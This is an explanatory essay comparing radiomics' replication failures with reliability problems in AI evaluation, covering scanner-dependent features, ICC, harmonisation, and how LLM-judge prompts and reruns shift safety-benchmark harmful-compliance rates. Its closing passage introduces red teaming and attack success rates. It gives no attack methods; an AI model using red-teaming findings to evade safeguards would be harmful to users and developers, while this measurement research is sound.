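# Why radiomics findings failed to replicate, and which of the same faults appear in AI evaluation

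## How a radiomics finding and an AI evaluation result are produced

Radiomics is a branch of medical imaging research. Software computes hundreds or thousands of numbers from a scan, and a statistical model uses a few of them to predict something about the patient, such as whether a lump is malignant or how long someone with lung cancer will live. The name dates from the early 2010s, but *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* (2025), a review from University Hospital Essen, finds much the same concepts in a 1978 paper and similar techniques, then called texture analysis, in the 1990s. Radiomics is attractive because hospitals already hold the scans, and a scan covers the whole tumour, while a biopsy samples one piece of it.

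AI evaluation means testing AI models, today mostly large language models, to find out what they can do and how safely they behave. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of test items (questions or tasks) with a rule for scoring the answers.

In both radiomics and AI evaluation, a long series of technical choices produces one headline number, and most people who read the number never see those choices. Radiomics has existed long enough for its results to have had a fair trial, and very few have come into use. Whether AI evaluation has the same faults should be judged one fault at a time, with evidence from both fields, which requires knowing how each field produces its numbers.

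### From a scan to a claim

Suppose a research group wants to predict lung cancer survival from CT scans. It usually starts with scans that hospitals took for ordinary care. Each scan is a three-dimensional grid of small boxes called voxels, whose brightness depends on how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. The scanner model, slice thickness and timing of the contrast dye depend on the hospital.

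Next, someone outlines the tumour, by hand or with software. Experts disagree about where a tumour ends. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (Neha and Shukla, 2026), a survey of the field, describes one common measure of their agreement, the Dice coefficient. It is twice the number of voxels that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their voxel counts. Two outlines of 100 voxels each that share 80 score 0.8.

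Software then computes the radiomic features, each by a fixed formula, from the voxels inside the outline. Some describe shape, such as volume or closeness to a sphere. Others describe intensity, such as mean brightness. Texture features describe how brightness varies from one voxel to the next. A typical one, contrast, is

Σ (i − j)² P(i, j),

where P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring voxel pairs in which one voxel has grey level i and the other grey level j. A perfectly even patch scores 0. A chequerboard of levels 1 and 4 scores 9, because side-by-side neighbours always differ by 3. The software can also filter the image first, to bring out fine or coarse detail, and compute the same features again on every filtered copy. This is how a modest list of formulas grows into thousands of features, many of them nearly duplicates of one another.

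The group now has far more features than it can use, often more than it has patients, and must discard most of them. *Radiomics and Machine Learning for Radiotherapy in Head and Neck Cancers* (Giraud, Giraud and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of nasopharyngeal cancer by Zhang and colleagues that had 176 patients and 2,803 features from MRI scans. Two radiologists outlined the tumours separately, and the researchers kept only features with an intraclass correlation (ICC) above 0.75. The ICC is the share of variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between patients rather than from how someone took the measurement, in this case who drew the outline. The researchers then dropped every feature without a statistically significant link to the outcome and kept the top tenth of the rest, using a ranking that penalises redundancy. Finally, they used LASSO, a form of regression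 that pushes weak features' weights to zero, to reduce the set to seven features.

The result is a radiomic signature, which consists of a few features and a weight for each. The group finds the weights by fitting a model to data from patients whose outcomes it already knows, usually with logistic regression for a yes-or-no outcome and Cox regression for survival time. A new patient's score is the sum of that patient's feature values, each multiplied by its published weight. Many studies then split patients at the median score and call one half high-risk and the other low-risk.

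The last step is validation, in which the group tests the model on patients who played no part in building it. This is necessary because a model with many features and few patients can fit chance patterns in the data used to build it. The test patients may be a held-back portion of the same hospital's patients, but it is better if they come from somewhere else. Testing the unchanged model on patients from elsewhere is called external validation. Medical papers often use "validation" for the final test, while in machine learning it often means the tuning stage, in which researchers compare versions of a model and pick one before a separate "test". In the nasopharyngeal study, the signature scored an AUC of 0.827 on the 123 patients used to build it and 0.792 on the other 53.

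### What AUC and the C-index measure

AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, a model might score five patients, two with malignant lumps and three with benign ones. It gives the malignant cases 0.9 and 0.4, and the benign cases 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a malignant case with a benign one. The patient at 0.9 ranks above all three benign patients, and the patient at 0.4 ranks above the two at 0.3 and 0.2. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

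The C-index is the equivalent measure for survival times, which are incomplete for patients who are still alive when the study ends or who lose contact with it. Suppose patient A died after 5 months, B after 12 and D after 20, while C was alive at 8 months and then lost contact. A died first, so A can be compared with each of the other three. B can also be compared with D. Nobody knows whether C outlived B or D, so those two pairs are excluded, leaving four. If the model's risk scores are 0.8 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.6 for D, it ranks A's three pairs correctly and B and D incorrectly, so the C-index is 3/4, or 0.75.

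Both measures depend only on the order of the predicted risks. A model that predicted exactly half of every patient's true risk of death would have the same AUC as one that predicted every risk correctly, but a doctor who relied on it would tell patients their risk was half what it really was. Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual outcomes, has to be checked in a separate analysis.

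### The founding study

The best-known radiomics study is *Decoding tumour phenotype by noninvasive imaging using a quantitative radiomics approach* (2014), by Hugo Aerts and colleagues. It was large for its time. According to the review *Development and clinical application of radiomics in lung cancer*, it covered 1,019 patients in seven cohorts, 788 with lung cancer and 231 with head-and-neck cancer, and computed 440 intensity, shape, texture and wavelet features. Wavelets are a type of filter that separates fine detail from coarse.

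Aerts and colleagues preferred stable features, and they had data to check stability. *FAIR‐compliant clinical, radiomics and DICOM metadata of RIDER, interobserver, Lung1 and head‐Neck1* (Kalendralis, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the public collections behind the study. In one, patients had two CT scans about 15 minutes apart with the same settings. In another, five experts separately outlined the tumours of 22 patients.

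The signature came from 422 lung cancer patients at a single Dutch centre and used four features, one from each family. Shi, Zhovannik and colleagues (2019) explain the features in *Distributed radiomics as a signature validation study using the Personal Health Train*. "Energy" estimates the overall density of the tumour region. "Compactness" compares the tumour with a perfect sphere. "Grey level run-length non-uniformity" measures how uneven the brightness is, averaged over 13 directions. The fourth feature is the same quantity after a wavelet filter.

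Aerts and colleagues then tested the signature on patients whose data had not been used to build it. Giraud and colleagues report a C-index of 0.65 in 225 lung cancer patients and 0.69 in each of two head-and-neck cohorts. The signature did better than tumour volume alone, and combining it with the standard staging system did better than staging alone. Aerts and colleagues interpreted the dominant features as a sign of heterogeneity within the tumour, a mix of cell populations that a biopsy can miss.

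This was a better design than most of what followed it, with separate cohorts, a second hospital and a second type of cancer. The effect, however, was modest. The p-value in the lung cohort was about three in a billion, which makes chance a poor explanation but doesn't measure how useful the score is. A C-index of 0.65 means that the signature put 65 of every 100 comparable pairs in the right order, while random guessing would get about 50 right. It is also a little odd that a signature built on lung cancer did better on head and neck tumours. Giraud and colleagues suggest this is because breathing blurs lung scans. Welch, McIntosh and colleagues (2019), in *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development*, concluded from a reanalysis that the signature was a stand-in for tumour volume.

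### From a test item to a claim

The AI example here is invented but ordinary, because no single AI evaluation has quite the standing in its field that the 2014 study has in radiomics. A developer wants to show that its new language model can repair faulty software. The benchmark has 300 items, each with a real program, a description of one bug, and a set of hidden checks that a correct repair will pass.

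A language model on its own only produces text, so software called a harness runs the evaluation. The harness gives the model each bug along with a prompt, the written instructions for the task and the format of the answer. It also gives the model tools for opening files and running commands, and passes back the results. It limits the time, the number of steps and how much text the model may generate, and it collects the repaired program when the model stops.

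The harness runs the hidden checks on each repair and counts it as a success if it passes them all. If the model repairs 204 of the 300 programs, its score is 68%. The score also depends on how the developer treats attempts, since the developer could allow one per program or several, and could count a program as solved if any attempt works. The claim based on the score tends to be broader, for example that the model "can fix most real-world bugs", or that it is a better programmer than a rival's model that scored 63%.

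Safety tests often have no such rule. Suppose a test measures how often a model complies with 400 requests for help with something harmful. The answers range from flat refusals to full instructions, and people take a long time to read them all. Many evaluators therefore use an LLM judge, a second language model with a written marking guide, to sort the answers into "complied" and "refused". If the judge marks eight as complied, the developer reports a rate of 2% and may conclude that the model is safe in this respect. That rate also depends on the judge's prompt and error rate.

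| Stage | Radiomics | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Patients | Test items |
| Conditions of measurement | Scanner, scan settings, software | Prompt, harness, limits on time and attempts |
| Expert judgement | Outline of the tumour | Writing of the items, answer key or marking guide |
| Raw result | Hundreds or thousands of features per patient | One answer, or a few, per item |
| From raw result to score | Selection of features, fitting of weights | Grading by rule or LLM judge, then averaging |
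| Headline number | AUC or C-index | Share of items solved, or of harmful requests refused |
| Claim | The signature predicts the outcome | The model has an ability, or behaves safely |

The table does not show one important difference. A radiomics study uses a model to measure patients, whereas an AI evaluation uses a benchmark, with its harness and grader, to measure a model. An ordinary benchmark score therefore does not involve searching thousands of candidate features or fitting weights to a few hundred cases, the steps at which a radiomics study most easily goes wrong. However, publishing a radiomics signature does not change the tumours, while developers can train the next model with a published benchmark in mind, or with its items in the training data.

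### Three ways to check a result

"Reproducibility" has several meanings. The Essen review uses it for the broad requirement that findings stay similar when conditions have not changed much, and applies it to both scans and statistics. Narrower terms are more useful here. Reproducing a result means getting it again from the same data with the same code, while replicating it means finding it again in new data. A result is robust if it holds under other reasonable choices on the same data, such as different software or another defensible way of selecting features.

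The 2014 signature shows why these distinctions matter. Shi and colleagues returned to the two lung cancer cohorts five years later. They could not strictly reproduce the original result because the original code was commercially confidential. Instead, they used open-source software with the same four features and fitted new weights. Their data had also changed a little, with longer follow-up, many more recorded deaths, and corrections to 34 cases in which an error in the treatment couch height had misplaced the tumour outline on the scan. Their study comes closest to a test of robustness. It was not a replication, because the patients were largely the same.

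The C-index was 0.58, compared with the original 0.65. Shi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two figures (p = 0.37), but with 221 patients in the test cohort, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 0.65. The data were therefore consistent with both the original result and a signature barely better than chance. Whether the signature beat chance at all depended on the test. A test on the C-index gave p < 0.0001, while a comparison of the survival curves of the high-risk and low-risk halves gave p = 0.09. Shi and colleagues had built the model without moving patient data between the hospitals, and a second run with all the data in one place also gave a C-index of 0.58.

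An earlier paper, *Radiomic feature clusters and Prognostic Signatures*, allows a looser comparison. It covers 878 patients in four lung and head-and-neck cohorts, a total that matches the four main cohorts of 2014, so these are probably the same people. It grouped the features into clusters before looking for links with survival, and reported a C-index of 0.60 for lung cancer and 0.68 for head-and-neck cancer. The head-and-neck figure hardly changed, while the lung figure was again lower. A replication requires other patients. *A Prospectively Validated Prognostic Model*, for example, computed the four features for its own head-and-neck patients, then applied the published weights and the published cut-off between high and low risk.

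The same three terms apply to AI evaluation, with some adjustment. Reproducing a score means running the same version of the model on the same items with the same harness. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so an exact rerun of the invented test above might give 199 repairs, or 208. After a year or two, the developer may have withdrawn the model. Replicating the score means using new items of the same kind. Testing its robustness means keeping the items but changing the prompt, the harness or the judge to another that a sensible evaluator might equally have chosen.

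### Many papers, almost no signatures in routine use

In May 2026, a search for "radiomics" in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, returned about 19,000 records, roughly two-thirds of them from 2023 or later. That count includes reviews and commentaries as well as original studies. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (Pozzi, D'Argenzio and colleagues, 2026), which reports the count, estimates that almost no handcrafted signatures are in routine clinical use. "Handcrafted" means that people fixed the formulas in advance, as in the 2014 study, whereas in deep learning a neural network works out its own features from the images.

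Horvat, Papanikolaou and Koh (2024) had been blunter about cancer two years earlier, in *Radiomics Beyond the Hype*. They counted almost 8,000 studies by December 2023 and wrote that no signature was in routine clinical use. Fewer than 20 of the studies had used data from clinical trials, and none had used radiomics prospectively to help make treatment decisions. Neither team surveyed hospitals, so both could have missed a signature in regular use at a single centre, though that would not change the conclusion much.

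By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled radiology devices, so the trouble isn't that medicine refuses software of this sort either. Pozzi and colleagues point out that comparing radiomics with these devices is not quite fair, because the deep-learning products among them mostly detect, sort or measure things that a radiologist can see and check. A radiomic signature typically predicts how a disease will progress or whether a treatment will work, which is harder to prove and to get approved.

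Their own explanation is that the field produces one kind of evidence much faster than another. "Paper-grade" evidence is good enough to publish. It typically comes from old records, with a test on patients from the same source and an AUC as the main result. "Decision-grade" evidence is good enough to change what a doctor does, and for that they set six minimum conditions:

1. external validation on independent data;
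2. a check of calibration;
3. an analysis plan that the researchers fixed beforehand and then left alone;
4. a comparison with the predictors that clinics already have;
5. a demonstration, by methods that weigh benefits against harms, that the signature adds something to those predictors;
6. a prospective trial in the clinic once the tool comes into use.

Even if many good studies establish beyond doubt that a feature goes with shorter survival, the evidence is still paper-grade if nobody has checked whether knowing the feature would improve any decision. Pozzi and colleagues think honest researchers can produce fragile evidence when journals and employers reward positive results, and they do not accuse the field of publishing falsehoods. The 2014 study meets the first condition and, with its comparisons against volume and staging, at least part of the fourth. It could not meet the sixth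 because its patients had already been treated.

People act on AI evaluation results much sooner than on radiomics findings. A hospital can ignore a radiomics paper for ten years without harming anyone except the researchers who wrote it. An AI developer may run a safety test in the weeks before a release and rely on the score when deciding whether to go ahead.

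## Radiomic features that change with the scanner, the settings and the software

A radiomic signature multiplies feature values by fixed weights. It can only work in a second hospital if tumours get roughly the same values there as they would in the first, and often they don't. The scanner, its settings and the analysis software all alter the values, even when the tumour is unchanged.

### Why one tumour gives different numbers

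A CT scanner measures how much of an X-ray beam gets through the body from many directions, and software reconstructs an image from those measurements. The hospital chooses the thickness of the image slices. Thicker slices average more tissue into each voxel, which blurs small bright and dark spots. The hospital also chooses a reconstruction kernel, a filter that makes the image either sharper and grainier or smoother. *Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics* (Zhao, 2021) describes a lung tumour in six reconstructions of a single scan, made at three slice thicknesses with either a sharp or a smooth kernel. The texture feature "contrast" differed between the reconstructions. Many of the scans in radiomics studies come from trials that needed them only to measure a tumour's diameter, so nobody had much reason to standardise these settings.

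The researchers then add choices of their own. CT brightness is in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1000 and water is 0. Texture formulas need a limited number of grey levels, so the software first sorts the brightness values into bins. Here is an invented patch of 16 voxels, with bins that start at 40:

| Brightness (Hounsfield units) | Grey levels, bins 5 units wide | Grey levels, bins 10 units wide |
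|---|---|---|
| 42 48 51 57 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 1 2 2 |
| 44 49 47 53 | 1 2 2 3 | 1 1 1 2 |
| 41 46 52 58 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 1 2 2 |
| 43 47 54 56 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 1 2 2 |

The patch has 12 pairs of side-by-side neighbours, and contrast is the average squared difference in grey level within those pairs. With narrow bins, 11 pairs differ by one level, so the contrast is 11/12, or 0.92. With wide bins, only four pairs differ by one level and the rest match, so the contrast falls to 4/12, or 0.33.

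A wider bin doesn't shrink every tumour's contrast in proportion. If it did, the change would matter little. Suppose every row of a second patch reads 49, 51, 51, 49. These values are close together, but they fall on either side of a bin edge at both widths, so the patch's contrast is 0.67 both times. The first patch has higher contrast than the second with narrow bins and lower contrast with wide bins. AUC and the C-index depend on the order of the patients, so changing the bin width can alter them too.

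Voxel shape also affects radiomic features. A voxel may be less than 1 mm across but 5 mm deep, so a neighbouring voxel in the next slice can be much further away than one in the same slice. Researchers usually resample the image into small cubes, which means estimating brightness at points the scanner never measured. In *Physically Aware Radiomics Without Interpolation*, Corral Fontecha, Miranda Bautista and colleagues (2026) instead modified a common software package to account for the true distances. In 685 lung nodules and 209 breast MRI scans, their method changed the features less than resampling did, leaving them almost as they were in the original images.

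### What the ICC measures

The usual measure of a feature's stability is the ICC. When each patient has two scans, Schwier, van Griethuysen and colleagues (2018), in *Repeatability of Multiparametric Prostate MRI Radiomics Features*, define it as

ICC = (B − W) / (B + W).

B measures variation between patients and equals twice the variance of the patients' average values. W measures disagreement between scans of the same patient and equals half the squared difference between each patient's two values, averaged over the patients.

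Suppose a feature takes the values 9 and 11 in one patient, 21 and 19 in another, and 29 and 31 in a third. The averages are 10, 20 and 30, so B is 200, W is 2 and the ICC is 0.98. If the scans still differ by 2 in every patient but the averages are 19, 20 and 21, B falls to 2 and the ICC falls to zero. The measurement is as precise as before, but the patients now differ too little for it to distinguish them.

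An ICC therefore describes a feature in a particular group of patients. Researchers commonly call values below 0.5 poor and values above 0.9 excellent, but Schwier and colleagues advise against fixed thresholds and instead compare each feature's ICC with that of tumour volume in the same patients. They studied 15 men who had two prostate MRI scans within two weeks, with no treatment in between. ICCs ranged from below zero to above 0.85, depending on the processing settings. A value below zero means that two scans of the same man differed more than scans of different men. Neither normalising the brightness nor filtering the images helped consistently. Each of these ICCs is a rough estimate because the study included only 15 men.

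Repeatability is agreement between scans from the same machine with the same settings. Agreement between scanners is harder to achieve, because one machine may give higher values than another for everybody. A version of the ICC that counts such an offset as error appears in *Quantitative MRI-based radiomics analysis identifies blood flow feature associated to overall survival*. For two scanners and n patients it is

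ICC = (R − E) / (R + E + (2/n)(S − E)),

where R is the mean square between patients, S the mean square between scanners, and E the disagreement left over. If three patients score 10, 20 and 30 on one scanner and 20, 30 and 40 on another, R is 200, S is 150 and E is zero, so the ICC is 0.67. Without the last term in the denominator it would be 1, because both scanners put the patients in the same order. The version with the last term measures "absolute agreement", and the version without it measures "consistency". A constant offset does no harm within one hospital, but it makes a published cut-off between high and low risk useless in the next.

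### Rescans, other scanners and other settings

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of radiomics among photon-counting detector CT and dual-energy CT systems*, tested agreement between scanners with a phantom, an artificial object that does not change between scans. Their phantom held 28 materials, including wood, rice, sponge, sand and cat litter. They scanned it on five CT systems from four manufacturers, twice at each of three radiation doses. They kept slice thickness, pixel size and outlines the same, and computed 93 brightness and texture features.

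When the same system repeated the scan minutes later, 97.1% of the features were repeatable. The mean ICC was 0.945 between doses on the same system, but 0.157 between systems at the same dose, where no feature exceeded 0.90. The best-matched pair, a Siemens and a GE system, averaged about 0.5, while two Siemens systems with different kinds of detector averaged only about 0.1. The rescan figure comes from a Bland–Altman analysis, which examines the differences between paired measurements, so the fairest comparison is between the mean ICCs of 0.945 and 0.157.

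The figure of 0.157 may still exaggerate the problem. Mean brightness is a standard feature in this set, and it too must have fallen short of 0.90. That is strange, since all CT scanners use the Hounsfield scale and should measure sand as denser than sponge. Perhaps the ICCs compared slices of the same material, which may differ very little, like the second group of patients above. Zhu and colleagues warn that a phantom's texture may not resemble that of living tissue, and that differences due to disease could outweigh differences between scanners.

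Radiomic features can also change when the same scanner repeats a scan. *Repeatability and reproducibility study of radiomic features on a phantom and human* reports that between 43% and 61% of 1,080 features reached an ICC of 0.9 when three scanners each scanned a phantom repeatedly. Many of those features came from filtered copies of the image.

Scans of patients avoid the problem of artificial texture. Researchers can rarely justify the radiation of scanning somebody on five machines, but they can produce many versions of an existing scan. *Reproducibility of CT Radiomic Features within the Same Patient* (Meyer, Ronald and colleagues, 2019) did this for 78 people with 151 liver tumours. Each person had 28 sets of images, which differed in dose, slice thickness, kernel and reconstruction algorithm. A feature counted as reproducible if a straight-line fit from one version to another explained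 at least 95% of its variation (R² ≥ 0.95). This threshold is strict, although it allows for a constant offset or a change of scale. Only 12 of 106 features (11%) passed for every variation, and only 13 passed when slice thickness alone changed. Pozzi and colleagues cite a later study on a photon-counting scanner, a newer type with finer resolution, in which no feature was robust to a change of slice thickness.

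Features that are stable in one kind of cancer may not be stable in another. Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing robustness of radiomic features by image perturbation*, computed 4,032 features from repeated CT scans. In 31 lung cancer patients, 73.5% of the features had an ICC of at least 0.90. In 19 head-and-neck patients, 34.0% did, and 27.7% did in both groups. The groups differed in scanning as well as cancer type. The lung patients had their second scan within 15 minutes under the same protocol, while the head-and-neck patients had theirs up to four days later under a different one. Still, the comparison is relevant to the 2014 signature, because Aerts and colleagues had checked stability on repeated lung scans and then applied the signature to head-and-neck tumours.

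Most studies have no repeated scans, so Zwanenburg and colleagues also tested a substitute. They distorted each scan slightly, some 30 or 40 times, and kept the features that barely changed. Adding noise alone was too easy a test, with more than 96% of features passing in both the lung and head-and-neck cancer groups. The best combination added noise, shifted the image, grew or shrank the outline and randomised its edge. Features that passed this test but failed on the real rescan made up 3.3% of all features in lung cancer and 10.0% in head-and-neck cancer. Only 30.7% of the head-and-neck features passed the distortion test, so about a third of those that passed were not stable. Distorting one machine's image also cannot reproduce the way another machine's detector works.

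Feature values also change when people outline the tumour differently, but apparently by less. Pozzi and colleagues cite a systematic review of 481 studies (Xue et al., 2021) as evidence that differences in how hospitals take the scan add more variability, especially in MRI. The studies differed so much that Xue and colleagues declined to estimate how reliable features are overall.

Readers often cannot check whether a study's settings were comparable. Zhao found that about 10% of CT radiomics studies of lung cancer reported both slice thickness and kernel in 2016, and about half did by 2020.

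### What a common standard fixed

Two software packages may give different feature values even for the same image and outline. An international group of researchers set up the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI) to address this. In *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative* (Zwanenburg, Vallières and colleagues, 2020), 25 teams each used their own software to compute features from a digital test image of 80 voxels. At the first attempt, no three teams agreed on a value for 232 of 302 features (77%). Agreement was nearly as poor when teams first computed features from a real lung cancer scan, with instructions for processing it.

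The causes were mostly mundane, such as different ways of interpolating between voxels or representing the outline, and confusion over names. From 2016 to 2019, the teams compared results every few weeks and corrected their software and the written definitions. They eventually agreed on reference values for 169 of 174 basic features. As a final check, nine teams computed the features from scans of 51 patients with soft-tissue sarcoma, and 166 of the features had excellent agreement on CT. A second phase later standardised image filters.

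This succeeded, and anyone can now test a radiomics package against the published values. However, the standard starts from a finished image. Two hospitals with fully compliant software will still get different values if one uses thick slices and the other thin ones, and the initiative's paper lists scanning, reconstruction and outlining as unsolved. *Finding Reproducible and Prognostic Radiomic Features in Variable Slice Thickness Contrast Enhanced CT* (Peoples, Hamghalam and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard also leaves many software settings open. In the invented patch above, 0.92 and 0.33 are both correct values of contrast, calculated with different bin widths.

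### Correcting the values afterwards

If a scanner shifts feature values predictably, researchers may undo the shift. Meyer and colleagues had images of every tumour under every setting, so they could fit a linear correction for each feature. When they applied these corrections and used only reproducible features, they grouped tumours more consistently across settings. The correlations measuring this consistency rose from 0.14–0.47 to 0.39–0.71.

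Hospitals that pool their data almost never have scans of the same patients from both machines, so most researchers use ComBat, a statistical method from genetics. The user divides the patients into batches, for example by scanner manufacturer. For each feature, ComBat estimates how much each batch's average and spread differ from the rest, then shifts and rescales the values so that the batches match. If one scanner's values are 10 units too high, ComBat subtracts about 10. It also pools information across features, which makes the estimates more stable when a batch is small.

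But batches may also differ for medical reasons. If one hospital treats more advanced cancers, its average for a feature may be higher because its patients are sicker, and ComBat can remove that difference along with the scanner's. Users can tell ComBat to preserve the effects of characteristics such as cancer stage, but only if they have recorded them.

Lozano-Montoya, Urbanos and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Batch-Variable Selection for ComBat-Based Radiomic Harmonization*, tested how well ComBat removes batch effects. Their program selects which scan settings ComBat should correct for, or leaves the data uncorrected if the differences between batches are small. They ran it on CT scans of 422 lung cancer patients, the public collection that Aerts and colleagues had used to build the 2014 signature, and on breast MRI scans of 980 patients. A score of 0 on their test meant that no batch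 effect remained. In the CT data, correcting for the kernel alone cut the score from 0.276 to 0.032. In the MRI data, correcting for slice thickness and manufacturer cut it from 0.680 to 0.325. No version of ComBat removed the effect of the magnet's field strength in the MRI data.

The correction did not improve predictions. For two-year survival in lung cancer, the AUC was 0.594 with uncorrected features and 0.584 with corrected ones. For response to breast cancer treatment, it was 0.697 before correction and 0.680 after, and in three outside groups of patients the differences were again too small to distinguish from chance. Lozano-Montoya and colleagues suggest that the variation they removed may have had little to do with the outcomes, and that a correction learned in one set of hospitals cannot remove variation specific to another. Earlier studies found gains in some cases and none in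 others. Applying ComBat where no batch effect exists can also create false differences between groups of patients, and fitting it before setting the test patients aside leaks information about them into the model.

### Stable features that predict nothing

Random measurement error weakens the correlation between a feature and an outcome. Under standard assumptions, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the feature's ICC. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.47 if the ICC were 0.9, but as 0.25 if the ICC were 0.25. Very unstable features are therefore poor predictors, but a stable feature can be a poor predictor too. A feature that recorded whether a tumour was in the left or right lung would be almost perfectly repeatable, but would probably be little use for predicting survival. Some texture features look stable largely because they correlate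 with tumour volume, which is easy to measure consistently.

Peoples and colleagues examined stability and predictive value together. They measured stability in 81 patients with liver metastases, using reconstructions at three slice thicknesses, and then built survival models from the scans of 197 other patients. The best model that ignored stability had a C-index of 0.630, and a model restricted to stable features reached 0.629. Discarding unstable features therefore made almost no difference to prediction, at least among patients from a single hospital. Zhao describes a lung cancer study in which survival models improved when the researchers kept only the features that changed little as patients breathed.

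A test within one hospital can easily miss differences between scanners. A feature may repeat almost perfectly on that hospital's scanner and predict well in the hospital's patients, including those held back for validation, but take quite different values on another manufacturer's machine.

Features from foundation models may be steadier. These models are large neural networks that learn general patterns from huge numbers of unlabelled images, so their features don't depend on handwritten formulas. Aberle, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the robustness of features generated by a foundation model from CT*, used six versions of each of 59 lung screening scans, combining three kernels with two slice thicknesses. They compared each version with a reference version using the concordance correlation coefficient, which is similar to the ICC. The average coefficients ranged from 0.937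 to 0.984, which is high for changes of kernel and slice thickness. The features also separated cancers from harmless nodules better than handcrafted features did, but their performance still varied with the version of the scan. Only seven of the nodules were cancers, too few to say much about prediction. Because all six versions came from the same scans, the experiment did not test agreement between scanners.

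## AI scores that change with the prompt, the harness and the judge

An AI model's score depends on the judge, the judge's instructions and the harness, much as a tumour's feature values depend on the scanner and its settings, and evaluators set these up in different ways. The effect is easier to study than in radiomics, because researchers can save a model's answers and grade the same ones repeatedly. Experiments published in 2026 found the same fault as in radiomics, though it matters much more for some uses of a score than for others.

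### Twelve prompts for one judge

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 requests for harmful behaviour. Six models each answered every request once. Zhang then wrote 12 prompts for the judge, all of which defined an answer as harmful if it gave specific, actionable information that enabled the behaviour. Half the prompts told the judge to split the answer into separate claims and check each one, and the other half asked for a single overall assessment. Half of each group also gave the judge an expert persona. Zhang worded each of these four combinations in three ways. Claude Sonnet 4-6 was the judge throughout.

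| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate, 12 prompts | Highest harmful rate, 12 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |

DeepSeek V3's rate moved by 24.2 points although its answers never changed. Most of the change came from how the judge's prompt was worded. Three prompts that all used the persona and the claim-by-claim method gave rates of 15.3%, 13.3% and 33.3%. The harshest described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the other two used phrases such as "expert in AI safety assessment".

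The order of the models was much steadier. Zhang measured it with Kendall's tau, which for six models is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / 15,

because six models make 15 pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The average between two judge prompts was 0.89, which means that a little under one pair in 15 changed places. A strict prompt raises the rate of nearly every model, so the order can survive when the rates do not. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts. Models close together were another matter. One prompt gave GLM-5 a harmful rate of 13.8% and Claude Sonnet 10.1%, while another gave them 15.0% and 16.8%. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests, the order of these two depended on the prompt in 84% of the resamples.

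The largest swing came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which made up a quarter of the benchmark. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points between prompts, enough to shift the overall rate by about 10 points. Whether a close paraphrase of a song lyric counts as harmful is debatable. The swing was only 3.5 points for cybercrime and 4.3 for chemical and biological requests, so the headline figure makes the judge look less reliable on dangerous subjects than it was. But 4.3 points is large relative to the average harmful rate for chemical and biological requests, which was only 5.5%. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot identify the most accurate prompt.

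### A steady average made of unsteady verdicts

A judge's verdicts can also change when the prompt stays the same. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested this on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers to the same question. The 500 questions and the answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini stayed fixed. GPT-4.1 judged each pair twice, with the answers in both orders, at "temperature zero", a setting meant to remove randomness that does not remove all of it on hosted models.

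Three identical runs gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But on average, 21.2% of the questions had a different outcome (win, tie or loss) from one run to another.

The average stayed steady because the changes went both ways. Between the first two runs, the results changed on 105 of nearly 500 questions, 56 in favour of GPT-4.1 mini and 49 in favour of o3-mini, a net shift of seven. Unrelated errors cancel like this, but when a prompt makes the judge harsher on every answer, averaging over more questions does not reduce the shift. This is probably why Zhang's harmful rates moved so much more than Arena-Hard's scores. Arena-Hard also asks the judge to compare two answers, which helps because a harsh judge is harsh on both.

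Yorke then changed the judge's instructions. Telling it to put accuracy first moved the average by only 0.5 points, but 26.9% of outcomes differed from the default, compared with 21.2% on a plain rerun. Asking for a verdict without reasoning lowered the average by 4.1 points and changed 41.6% of outcomes, mostly because the judge called far more ties. Yet the judge was more repeatable when it gave no reasoning, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun. A repeatable verdict may still be wrong, just as some stable radiomic features predict nothing.

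The 21.2% figure is probably higher than usual, because Yorke chose two models that were almost level, and close verdicts change more often. Among questions that the default judge had scored as exact ties, 43.4% changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner. Yorke cites another 2026 study, by Ayyagari, in which four judges changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts.

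Agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools, show the same pattern. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent with nothing changed between them. The quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others.

Only the average matters when comparing two models on a leaderboard, but developers also use single verdicts as training labels, to decide whether a person reviews a worrying answer, or to detect that an update has broken something that used to work. In those uses, nothing offsets a wrong verdict. A model's rank can also change between runs on a crowded leaderboard. The three identical runs would have placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models, because its neighbours' scores were so close.

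### When attack success rates can be compared

In red teaming, testers try to get a model to do things its developer has forbidden. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides the attack worked. Researchers use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack method is stronger.

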